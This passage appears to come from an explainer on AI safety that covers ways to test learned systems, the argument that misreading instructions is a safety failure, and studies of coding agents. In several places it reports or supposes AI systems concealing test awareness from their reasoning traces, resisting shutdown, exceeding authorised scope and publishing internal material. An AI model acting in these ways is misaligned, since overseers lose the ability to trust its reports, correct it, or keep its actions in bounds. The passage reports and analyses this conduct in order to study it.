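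There is separate evidence that Mythos Preview's traces are incomplete. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, they found signs that it suspected a test but had not written this in its reasoning. The training error may not be the cause, since a model trained without it might have done the same. Either way, an investigator using these traces after an incident should treat the absence of a written plan to break a rule as only weak evidence that the model's action was an accident, though the presence of such a plan is still strong evidence that it was not.

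## Finding programming errors in learned systems

The mistake in the office worker's file tool is easy to test for. A tester creates two folders, "drafts" and "old drafts", asks the tool to delete the second, and checks which folders remain. This is a unit test, which runs a small piece of code on an input whose correct result the tester already knows. The assistant's model is harder to test, because nobody has written down the correct summary of an email that arrived this morning.

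A test oracle is a way of determining the correct output for a test. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the oracle problem as a situation where checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. Companies can pay people to label examples with the right answers, but labels are expensive and cover few of the inputs a system will meet. Even with a label, a wrong answer doesn't prove that there is a bug. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) points out that no neural network is guaranteed to classify every input correctly. A spam filter with flawless code might still misclassify 5% of emails.

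Testers therefore check for properties that any correct program must have, which they can do without knowing the correct output. These tests can show that code differs from what its developers meant, but not that the developers meant the wrong thing. For example, if the code that rewards the file-tidying assistant for each file it removes counts the files perfectly, it has no programming error, but the assistant may still learn to delete files that people need.

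### Checks on the training code

The cheapest check takes a few seconds, before any training. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An untrained model with ten classes should give each a probability of about 0.1, so the loss should start near −ln(0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.30. For a spam filter with two classes, it should start near ln 2, or 0.69. A ten-class model that starts at 4.61, which is ln 100, may have 100 outputs by mistake. A negative value suggests that somebody has reversed a sign.

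The next check is to train the model repeatedly on one small batch of perhaps 20 examples. A network with thousands of weights should be able to memorise the examples and bring the loss close to zero. If it can't, the weights may not be changing, or the inputs may not be reaching the model.

Both checks would miss the spam filter's shifted labels. The starting loss doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, and a network can memorise 20 wrong labels as easily as 20 right ones. Comparing the filter with the simplest possible rule, which labels every email "harmless", would help more. If the filter scores no better than that rule, it has probably learned nothing.

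In reinforcement learning, a developer can also calculate the reward for a few cases where it is obvious which should score higher. If the aim is a cheerful style, a cheerful sentence should score higher than an insult, so this test exposes a reversed sign in the reward. But the tidying assistant's reward would pass a test that expects five points for five deleted files.

Other checks run during training. Wardat and colleagues built a tool that monitors the numbers inside a network and reports problems such as weights that stop changing, a loss that starts to rise, or results that are no longer valid numbers. Of 40 faulty models from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected 34, only slightly more than the 32 detected by the best check built into Keras. Its main advantage was that it located the fault in 21 models, while the Keras checks located none.

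In one example, a classifier failed to learn because its programmer had chosen a loss meant for predicting quantities and had left out a necessary step in two layers. The tool raised an alarm within about two seconds but pointed to the second layer, so the programmer still had to trace the problem back to the loss. All 40 models were faulty, so the detection figures don't show how often the tool would raise an alarm about a sound one.

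### Checks on data and serving

Data validation means checking the examples against rules before training on them. The rules might require that no values are missing, that pixel values lie between −1 and 1, and that about a tenth of the emails are spam. These checks would also miss the shifted labels, because each email and each label is valid on its own.

A person who reads some of the examples exactly as the training code receives them has a better chance. With the labels shifted and 10% of the emails spam, about 18% of the pairs would be wrong. The chance that 20 randomly chosen pairs all look right is

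0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The reader has to know what belongs there, and a rare fault could still escape such a small sample.

After training, a tester can run the same inputs through the training code and the serving code and compare the numbers after each step. The first step where they differ is where to look for the error. If the training code halves an input and the serving code doesn't, the difference appears immediately. A saved model needs the same comparison after it is reloaded. Tambon and colleagues show a Keras model losing its accuracy on reloading, using only four training examples and a few lines of code. These comparisons miss any mistake that both sides share, including a badly chosen reward, since the serving code runs whatever model the training produced.

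### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to a question may still know how changing the question should affect the answer. Metamorphic testing tests a system against such rules, called metamorphic relations. According to *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), typical relations for language models involve paraphrases or synonyms that should leave the output unchanged.

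Suppose a tester has 500 emails without labels. She runs the spam filter on each, replaces one word with a synonym, and runs it again. The verdict changes for 40 emails, so the violation rate is

40 ÷ 500 = 8%

She then reads the 40 pairs. In 15 of them, the replacement changed the meaning, as when "the meeting room is free" became "the meeting room is complimentary". That leaves 25 genuine violations, or 5%. In each, the filter must have been wrong about one version of the email, but the test doesn't show which.

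*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates metamorphic testing for language models. The study behind it, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,297 groups of tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that the models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for individual relations. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. If those were typical, about 11% of tests revealed genuine violations.

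Newer models would probably make fewer real mistakes, but the ambiguous pairs would remain, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the violations and make the tests less efficient. A violation also does not point to a line of code the way a failed unit test usually does. The cause may lie in the model's weights and training data rather than in a programming error.

Relations that involve the software rather than the language are better suited to finding bugs. For example, the answer to a request should not depend on how many other requests the server is processing with it. Ambiguous wording cannot explain a violation of this rule, and one of Anthropic's serving bugs appeared only when certain numbers of requests were processed together. Testers have to hold the model's random choices constant, or the answers will differ even without a bug.

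Metamorphic testing misses consistent errors. The filter with shifted labels calls every email harmless, so it satisfies any relation that requires the verdict to stay the same. Testers could expose the error with a relation that requires a change, such as a higher spam score when a link to a known scam is added to an email. The tidying assistant could also pass a test that rephrases the user's request, if it deletes the same files each time.

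### Differential and mutation testing

In differential testing, the tester runs the same calculation in two ways, for example with different libraries or on different chips, and compares the results, so each version serves as an oracle for the other. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three. Its engineers reproduced the fault in Google's compiler with a short program, which gave correct results on an ordinary processor. This helped to show that the mistake was not in the program itself.

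The results rarely agree to the last digit, because chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders. Testers have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and even experts can find this hard. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which PyTorch calculated different gradients depending on whether it had first compiled the code for speed. PyTorch's developers gave the report high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided the difference was acceptable rounding and not a bug.

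Differential testing misses faults that both versions have. If programmers wrote both versions from the same mistaken formula, both will give the same wrong answer. Two correct implementations of the tidying assistant's reward will also give the same number of deleted files.

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch bugs. The tester makes many copies of the program and plants one small bug in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a missing step in preparing the data. If the tests catch 35 of 50 planted bugs, their score is 70%, and the other 15 show which parts of the program need better tests.

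Mutation testing, which plants bugs to see whether tests catch them, is harder to use on training code. Training can compensate for a planted bug, and results vary from run to run, so a tester may have to train each copy several times to see whether it is worse. Tambon and colleagues mention earlier research in which some planted bugs did not change a model's accuracy and a library's unit tests were less likely to catch changes to parameter values. They add that planted bugs may not resemble real ones. Catching most planted bugs is also no evidence that the objective is right. For example, if the reward is mistakenly set to the number of deleted files and the tests check for that number, they will catch every planted change to the rule and so help to preserve the mistake.

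### Fuzzing the libraries

Fuzzing means automatically generating many test inputs and running a program on them to see whether it fails. It works well for crashes, which are easy to recognise. For silent bugs, the fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to check whether the output is correct, and a check that suits one function in a library may make no sense for another.

Zhang and colleagues built a fuzzer, TransFuzz, that takes its oracles from old bug reports. They had compared 100 reports of silent bugs in PyTorch and found that when two functions did similar jobs in similar circumstances, similar checks tended to expose their bugs. The correlation was moderate, at 0.56. TransFuzz works in four steps:

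1. A language model reads the report of a bug that developers have already fixed. It extracts the function involved, the circumstances that trigger the bug and a check that reveals it.
2. The system ranks the library's other functions by how closely their purpose resembles that of the faulty one.
3. Starting with the closest matches, a language model writes a test program for each function, adapting the circumstances and the check. If a function turns out to have a bug, the system also tests the functions most similar to it.
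4. When a check fails, a language model compares the original report with a log of what the test program did, and decides whether the bug is real.

One old bug report concerned a function that checks whether an NVIDIA graphics chip supports a certain number format. On a computer without such a chip, the function raised an error instead of returning "no". TransFuzz tested the equivalent function for another type of chip and found that it returned a wrong answer.

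The final review is necessary because a check that is valid for one function may be wrong for another. In another old bug, PyTorch gave different results for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz applied the same check, that swapping the inputs should not change the result, to a function that calculates the remainder after division. The results should differ there, because dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 3 by 7 leaves 3, so the review rejected the report.

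TransFuzz used 7,466 old reports to find 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch. Of these, 23 had been there for more than three years, and a comparison between an ordinary processor and a graphics chip would have missed 30. TransFuzz also found 48 bugs that cause crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, a library from Huawei. The PyTorch run produced 35,909 test programs and cost $89 in language model fees.

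This is a good yield for the money, although not all of the 31 bugs would spoil a model. Seven were wrong messages, and 14 were functions that did not work as expected in some other way, several involving random-number settings. Four gave wrong outputs and one gave a wrong gradient, which can directly corrupt training. About 29% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were false alarms, so somebody still has to check its reports. The language model that Zhang and colleagues chose for the review can also reject real bugs. It accepted about 90% of them on a separate test set.

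TransFuzz is unlikely to find a silent bug unlike any in the old reports. It also tests only the library, so it would not find the shifted labels, which came from the developer's own loading code. Nor would it find reward code that uses the library correctly but sets a bad objective.

### Formal verification

Each test described so far tries particular inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has some property for every input in a stated set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to be proved as

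∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs, and ψ (psi) is the property that the output must have for every x in X. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove this or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. The most widely studied property is that small changes to an input leave its label the same, and a certificate of resistance to attack guarantees this same property. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) emphasises that somebody has to state the property in exact mathematical terms before any proof can start. So far, this is possible for properties like "the label stays the same" but not for ones like "this is a good summary".

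Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the calculation with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next calculates z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation, the verification method that needs the least computation, calculates the possible range of each number layer by layer. It gives a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for z. This range is too wide because the method doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs.

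Suppose the verifier has to prove that z never exceeds 3. This is true, but the calculated range of −4 to 4 is too wide to prove it. The verifier can divide the inputs into smaller sets and repeat the calculation for each. If x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at most 1, so z is at most 3. The other three combinations of positive and negative inputs give limits no higher than 3, so the proof is complete.

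More precise methods track how the numbers depend on one another and need fewer divisions, but in the worst case the number of divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network. Whether a tool can handle a network therefore depends on the property being checked and how many inputs can vary, as well as on the number of weights. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that seven tools attempted that year. The table lists some of them.

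| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
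| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes leave the label the same |
| Generator of road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels leave the label the same |

These are the sizes of the problems posed, and the tools did not solve all of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. It had about two minutes for each collision-advice problem, some of which took days to solve when researchers first posed them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have since completed a proof for one of the larger CIFAR-100 networks by splitting its weights between two graphics processors. They identify memory as the main practical limit.

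Language models are far beyond this range. They are transformers, which repeatedly multiply together numbers that all depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that such products are hard to bound tightly, and that loose bounds cause frequent false alarms. The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. These models label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

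The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Proofs are practical only for sets of inputs with a structure that the verifier can use, such as all texts that fit a template.

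Verifiers can have bugs of their own, and some of the competition's problems exist only to expose them. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but not on another. They counted 7 wrong or unsupported verdicts in the main part when a counterexample had to work exactly on their own computers, and 58 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Both counts exclude SobolBox, which relies on sampling instead of proof. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to know whether it allows for rounding on the chip that will run the network.

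A proof also doesn't cover the software around the network. The sentence classifier's proof covers 4,000 weights but not the much larger language model that turns each sentence into numbers. A verifier also proves only the property it is given. For example, it could prove that the tidying assistant always deletes at least one file from a full folder, and a developer who wanted as many deletions as possible might consider that a success.

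### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only when real users send requests. In a staged rollout, developers give a new version to a small group first and extend it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic did this, along with benchmark tests and spot checks, and still missed the three bugs in its serving system.

A small group may simply not send enough requests. If a fault affects 1 request in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 30,000 requests is

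1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Somebody also has to recognise the error. A Thai word in an English reply is easier to recognise as a fault than a single weak answer, which looks like ordinary bad luck. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test can be very sensitive, but it detects only the kind of fault that its developers have already thought of.

A rollout also can't reveal a fault that a later change makes worse, as happened when Anthropic redistributed work among its servers, so developers need to keep sending test questions through the live system. They can make small declines easier to see by comparing two versions question by question. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, a new version misses 30 that the old one got right and gets right 5 that the old one missed. The score falls by only 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance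 if each version had answered different questions. But if the versions were equally good, the 35 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split of 30 to 5 would be very unlikely.

These tests measure only the qualities their questions cover. Anthropic says it also needs continuous reports from users. Complaints about missing files might be the first sign that the tidying assistant's reward was wrong, because a test that counts deleted files would show steady improvement.

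Runtime monitors, such as the one Dietterich and Horvitz proposed, check individual actions instead of average quality. A simple version for the office worker's assistant would compare each of the model's requests with the command that reaches the operating system. The request is to delete one folder, "old drafts", but the command names two, "old" and "drafts", so the monitor can block the command. This check doesn't depend on which folder the worker meant, so it doesn't need an oracle for the model's decision. The monitor would miss the bug if it used the same faulty code to read folder names.

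It is harder to check actions against the designer's core intentions, as Dietterich and Horvitz wanted, because somebody has to turn those intentions into rules. One rule might require the assistant to ask before deleting any file edited in the past month. This could protect the worker's report even from the tidying assistant, whose code has no bug. But a developer who believes that more deletions are always better would have no reason to write this rule, because its author has to recognise that some files matter more than a tidy folder.

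## Why misreading an instruction counts as a safety failure

An assistant whose code passes every test, and which no attacker has touched, can still delete the office worker's report because it took "old drafts" to mean something she did not. Someone might call that bad service rather than a safety failure, like a waiter bringing the wrong soup. The argument for treating it as a safety failure has four steps:

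1. A person who gives an instruction leaves most of the constraints on it unsaid.
2. A system that acts on the words alone may therefore do something that person would have forbidden.
3. The harm grows with the speed and reach of the system's actions, and with how hard they are to undo.
4. Secure, bug-free code does not prevent the harm, because it faithfully carries out the wrong action.

The airport ride that Dietterich and Horvitz imagined shows the first two steps. If the airport is 20 miles away, the trip takes 20 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 9.6 minutes at 125. The passenger asked only to get there "as quickly as possible", so by her request the faster trip is better. She could add "without speeding", but then she would also have to rule out driving on the pavement, ignoring red lights and leaving her luggage behind. People don't list such things because another person would already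 know them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gives the example of a robot that might cook the cat if it has to make a high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house.

The fourth step holds because the assistant can't do what the worker asked without permission to delete files. A test of the file tool would show that it removed exactly the files the model named.

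### Wiener on machines that people can't stop in time

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can act too fast for people to correct them. He rejected the common belief that people can always step in because they built the machine. He pointed to programs that learned to play draughts from records of earlier games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. A designer may not understand such a machine's choices until long after it has acted, when it is too late for criticism to help.

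Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia. The patient's muscles work, but he can't stand because he gets no information about the position of his body. Likewise, an operator may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Production was slow enough for him to intervene, but he found out too late that he needed to.

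A rough formula combines the two problems:

harm ≈ actions per second × seconds until somebody intervenes × harm per action

If a colleague takes half a minute to step in, a clerk who shreds one file every ten seconds will have destroyed three files, while an assistant that deletes 50 files a second will have deleted 1,500. If the assistant misreads the same request in 200 offices, it will delete 300,000. But if deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month, each deletion does almost no harm.

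Wiener also used stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought the same could happen with a machine that learned to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He concluded that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a 1964 passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he added that people would have to ask such a machine the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it would answer them.

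This conclusion depends on people being unable to intervene in time. Engineers can therefore reduce the danger by making a system's actions slower, more visible or easier to reverse, even if the system gets no better at understanding instructions.

### Russell and the wrong objective

A programmer gave Wiener's machines their goal, whereas the airport passenger speaks to the car directly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes an argument that covers both cases. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that this works for a board game, but that in the real world there is very little chance of stating an objective completely and correctly. He illustrates the problem with people who get three wishes from a genie and always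 use the third to undo the first two.

Russell expects a wrong objective to become more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. A strong optimiser can immediately find a harmful shortcut that a weak one may never find. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he adds that a superintelligent machine would try to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve its objective if it is off. That part of the argument concerns systems that plan far ahead. The worker's assistant could do damage without resisting anyone, because the report was gone before she knew anything was wrong.

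Russell's main present-day example is social media. Algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks can do so by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. In 2019 he wrote that this had disastrous consequences for democratic systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. The cautious version is easier to defend, since many other things affect politics. The example supports the general argument about unstated constraints, but it is not a case of misreading a user, because the companies chose the objective.

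Russell proposes replacing the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. A command is then evidence of what somebody wants, not the objective itself.

The office worker's request shows how uncertainty changes the best action. Suppose her assistant is considering whether to delete every draft that nobody has opened for two weeks. It estimates a 90% chance that she wants this, which would be worth 1 to her, and a 10% chance that it would destroy work she needs, which would be worth −50. The expected value of deleting at once is

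0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows her the list first, she will approve the deletion only if she wants it, so the expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

In general, if U is the uncertain value of an action to her and E stands for the average over the possibilities, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the value of the best choice the assistant can make by itself. If the assistant were certain she wanted the deletion, it would expect no benefit from asking. Russell reports a result based on similar reasoning: a machine uncertain about a person's preferences never has a reason to prevent that person from switching it off.

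The calculation assumes that the worker answers correctly and that asking does not inconvenience her. Russell recognises that people are less reliable than this. A machine that took every human action as a deliberate choice would infer that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine might learn to influence them so that they were easier to satisfy. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) notes that the approach depends on machines working out what people truly prefer, which people have long tried to do themselves.

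### Whether better models will outgrow the problem

Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When a command produced an error, the user could type "DWIM" and the computer would guess what they had wanted. It was right surprisingly often. Someone could conclude that misunderstanding is an ordinary lack of ability, which developers have been reducing for decades, and need not be listed alongside attacks.

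Language models give this objection a lot of support. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers first train current models on a vast amount of human writing. The models therefore have to learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty". Such a system is not much like a genie that has never heard of traffic laws, so the crudest literal readings should become rarer.

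A lack of ability can be a safety problem. Weak brakes affect a car's performance, but they also make it unsafe, even if next year's car will have better ones. Dietterich and Horvitz warn that an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources, such as large weapons systems, major parts of the financial markets or devices that can make biologically active molecules, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

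People also give more work to systems that make fewer mistakes. If an assistant misreads 1 request in 100 and gets 100 requests a week, it makes one mistake a week. A better assistant that misreads 1 in 1,000 but gets 5,000 requests a week makes five. Its users may check its work less often, so each mistake may go uncorrected for longer. Better models alone don't guarantee less total harm, though it could still fall if the error rate drops faster than use grows.

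Sometimes the system doesn't have the information it needs. If the worker had two folders of old drafts and had told nobody which one she wanted to keep, no assistant, however capable, could work it out from the word "old". A more capable assistant should be better at noticing that it doesn't know. In the original example, the assistant did have a clue, because one folder had exactly the name she typed, and a careful human assistant would probably have checked that folder first. Better models will therefore prevent many misreadings, though people still record misreadings by current ones.

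### Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that misreadings matter but does not count them as failures of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, not how much it knows or how well it does the job. Christiano says an aligned assistant could misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect.

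In Christiano's example, an assistant tries to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano considers the assistant aligned because it is trying to do "what H wants", under that description. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, which looks at the particular thing H wants, the assistant fails because it is trying to buy apples rather than oranges. The office worker's assistant was aligned in Christiano's sense if it deleted her report in an honest attempt to give her the tidy folder it thought she wanted.

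Christiano drew the line there because he thought a broader definition would include many problems that were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. Teaching an assistant how offices name their folders makes it less likely to misread a request, but it does nothing about a system that is pursuing a different goal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment" and described the stereotypical opposite as an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

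Christiano also admits that broader definitions are defensible and that his own is "extremely imprecise". One difficulty is deciding what an AI is trying to do. He says it would be a mistake to assume that it must be trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people do not generally aim to have as many children as possible.

His distinction is compatible with calling a misreading a safety failure, because he sorts failures by motive and a safety engineer sorts them by harm. A nurse who misreads a prescription and gives ten times the right dose is trying to help the patient, but the hospital will still record a safety incident without needing to question her motives. Motive matters later, because a well-meaning assistant can be expected to help restore the files and accept correction, while a system with some other aim might hide what it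 had done.

Christiano's account also adds something to Russell's calculation. An aligned AI, he says, should decide whether to ask a question by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. Suppose the interruption costs the worker 0.2. Asking is then worth 0.7 instead of 0.9, which is still far better than −4.1. But if the files go to a recycle bin and a wrong deletion costs her only 1, deleting at once is worth

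0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

and the assistant should go ahead without asking. It could get this judgement wrong too, for example by underestimating how much the files matter to her. An investigator therefore has two possible mistakes to look for, the wrong guess and the failure to check it.

### Understanding without caring

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and others who share his view think misunderstanding is the wrong thing to worry about. The slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" sums up their argument. They expect a highly capable system to be able to work out what people mean, perhaps better than people can themselves. But whether it acts on that knowledge, they argue, depends on what its developers built it to pursue, which they had to settle before it became so capable. Telling the system to "do what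 we really mean" doesn't solve the problem, because that instruction works only on a system that already follows such instructions as intended.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees. According to Russell, Brooks thinks a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that this understanding would not help. If the best plan for achieving a goal harms people, then whoever set the goal left out something that people value. The machine may recognize the harm, but its objective gives it no reason to avoid harming people. Russell draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately aims for. For example, he says, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses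 divisible by 17.

An older story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, often comes up in this dispute. An imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, brings about whichever future scores highest on a function that its user supplies. It has a Regret Button, and futures in which the user presses it get a huge negative score. The user, who wants to save his mother from a burning building, begins to regret the result and reaches for the button. A flaming beam kills him before he can press it, so that future avoids the penalty and scores well.

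The story raises two difficulties: writing down everything a person values and getting a powerful system to act on it. Language models have made the first look easier than it did when Yudkowsky wrote, since they can usually tell a good rescue from a fatal one if somebody describes both. Their answers are weaker evidence about the second. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the behaviour of today's systems shows little about what a much more capable one would do with far more options. It adds that an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way" to leave them anything. The forum essay on human-like motivations is more hopeful because current models acquire human concepts early, but it grants that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. Experiments on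 current models can't settle whether future systems will act on what people value.

Even if Bensinger is right about the greater danger, misreadings can do serious harm. A system that misunderstands the worker will delete the report even if it cares about her, just as a system that understands her but doesn't care will. Both failures can occur in current systems, and in 2026 developers reported that some systems had acted against instructions they understood.

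The argument about caring exposes a gap in Dietterich and Horvitz's proposed remedy. The forum post that criticised their January 2015 version also complained that they did not engage with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem. Their October article partly answers this by discussing an "intelligence chain reaction", in which an AI designs ever more intelligent versions of itself. They say this conflicts with what computer scientists understand about the limits of learning and reasoning, though they allow that self-design could still lead to significant jumps in ability. They also call for new safety practices if further study finds a significant risk.

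Dietterich and Horvitz describe many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on the airport ride, in which people failed to instruct the system correctly. On Bensinger's view, a car could understand its passenger perfectly and still drive at 125 miles an hour. This is a fair point, because reasoning about intentions is not enough unless the system also acts on its conclusions. The separate monitor they suggested is more useful here because it checks what the system does, whatever the reason, though a system much more capable than its monitor might still find a way around it.

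### Judging a misreading by its harm

Someone who has to decide next week whether to approve an assistant doesn't need agreement on what "alignment" means. If the assistant misreads an instruction and buys apples instead of oranges, that is hardly a safety failure, unless the person is allergic to apples. If it gives a patient the wrong dose because a note was ambiguous, that is a safety failure, even if it was trying to do what its user wanted and Christiano would therefore call it aligned.

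For each action an assistant may take, the examiner can ask how much damage it could do before anybody noticed, how many people it would affect and whether they could undo it. The answers may justify adding a recycle bin, limiting how many files the assistant can delete at once, or requiring it to show the user a list first. These measures limit the damage from a misunderstanding, and some also help if the assistant understood the request and ignored it.

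The cause still matters when developers decide what to repair. Giving the assistant more information about the worker's folders, or having it ask her a question at the right moment, may prevent another misreading. Neither is likely to help if, according to its log, the assistant correctly described the folder she meant just before deleting a different one.

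## How instructions come to be misread

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 public sessions between developers and coding agents and used a language model to find the points where a developer objected to what the agent had done. They kept 16,118 breakdowns that the conversation clearly supported. In 26.95% of them, the agent had acted on a misreading of the request. In 38.33% it had broken a rule the developer had stated, and in 10.20% it had gone beyond the task. A breakdown could have more than one of these labels.

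Most of the breakdowns wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust, and fewer than 10% did more serious damage. The count leaves out mistakes that developers quietly fixed. A bad outcome doesn't prove that an agent misread an instruction, since an agent can break a rule that it interpreted correctly. An investigator has to compare the person's words with the prompt the model received and the action it took to find out which happened.

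### Ambiguous references

An ambiguous reference is a phrase that fits more than one thing, as "old drafts" fitted both a folder and a description of certain files. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that run and maintain software, tested what happens when an instruction is ambiguous in this way. The study varied how clearly the instruction identified its target, how clearly it expressed the user's intention, and how much damage a mistake could do.

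When agents went beyond what the user had authorised, the main reason was an unclear target. Vague wording about the intention mattered less, because an agent could usually work out the meaning if the instruction could apply to only one thing. The logs showed that the agents knew how to use their tools, but they picked a plausible target from the surrounding context and acted on it without asking.

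Suppose an engineer writes "restart the test server" when there are three test servers. If the context makes one server 50% likely and the others 25% each, the agent's best guess will be wrong half the time. The possible damage made almost no difference to the quality of the agents' actions. This fits poorly with Christiano's view that an assistant should consider how important a decision is before acting without asking, although the comparison covers only the runs in which agents went ahead.

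A request can also be ambiguous about the result. In one session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked for pagination, meaning buttons that take the reader from page to page. The agent instead built a list that loads more items as the reader scrolls. Both are common ways to show a long list. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of misread requests to a gap of this kind in the developer's wording.

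### Unstated constraints

A request can state its goal clearly and still leave out an important condition. In early 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was preparing code-related material for an internal user and posted it as a public gist, a GitHub page for sharing code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a document on its abilities and safety tests, describes this as a leak of internal technical material against the user's intent, but does not estimate the damage.

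People who ask a colleague for a document rarely add "and don't publish it". If this user didn't say so, the model probably missed an unstated constraint, perhaps because a public page was the easiest way to share a link. If the user did say to keep the material internal, the model either misread that instruction or ignored it. Anthropic's short description fits all of these possibilities.

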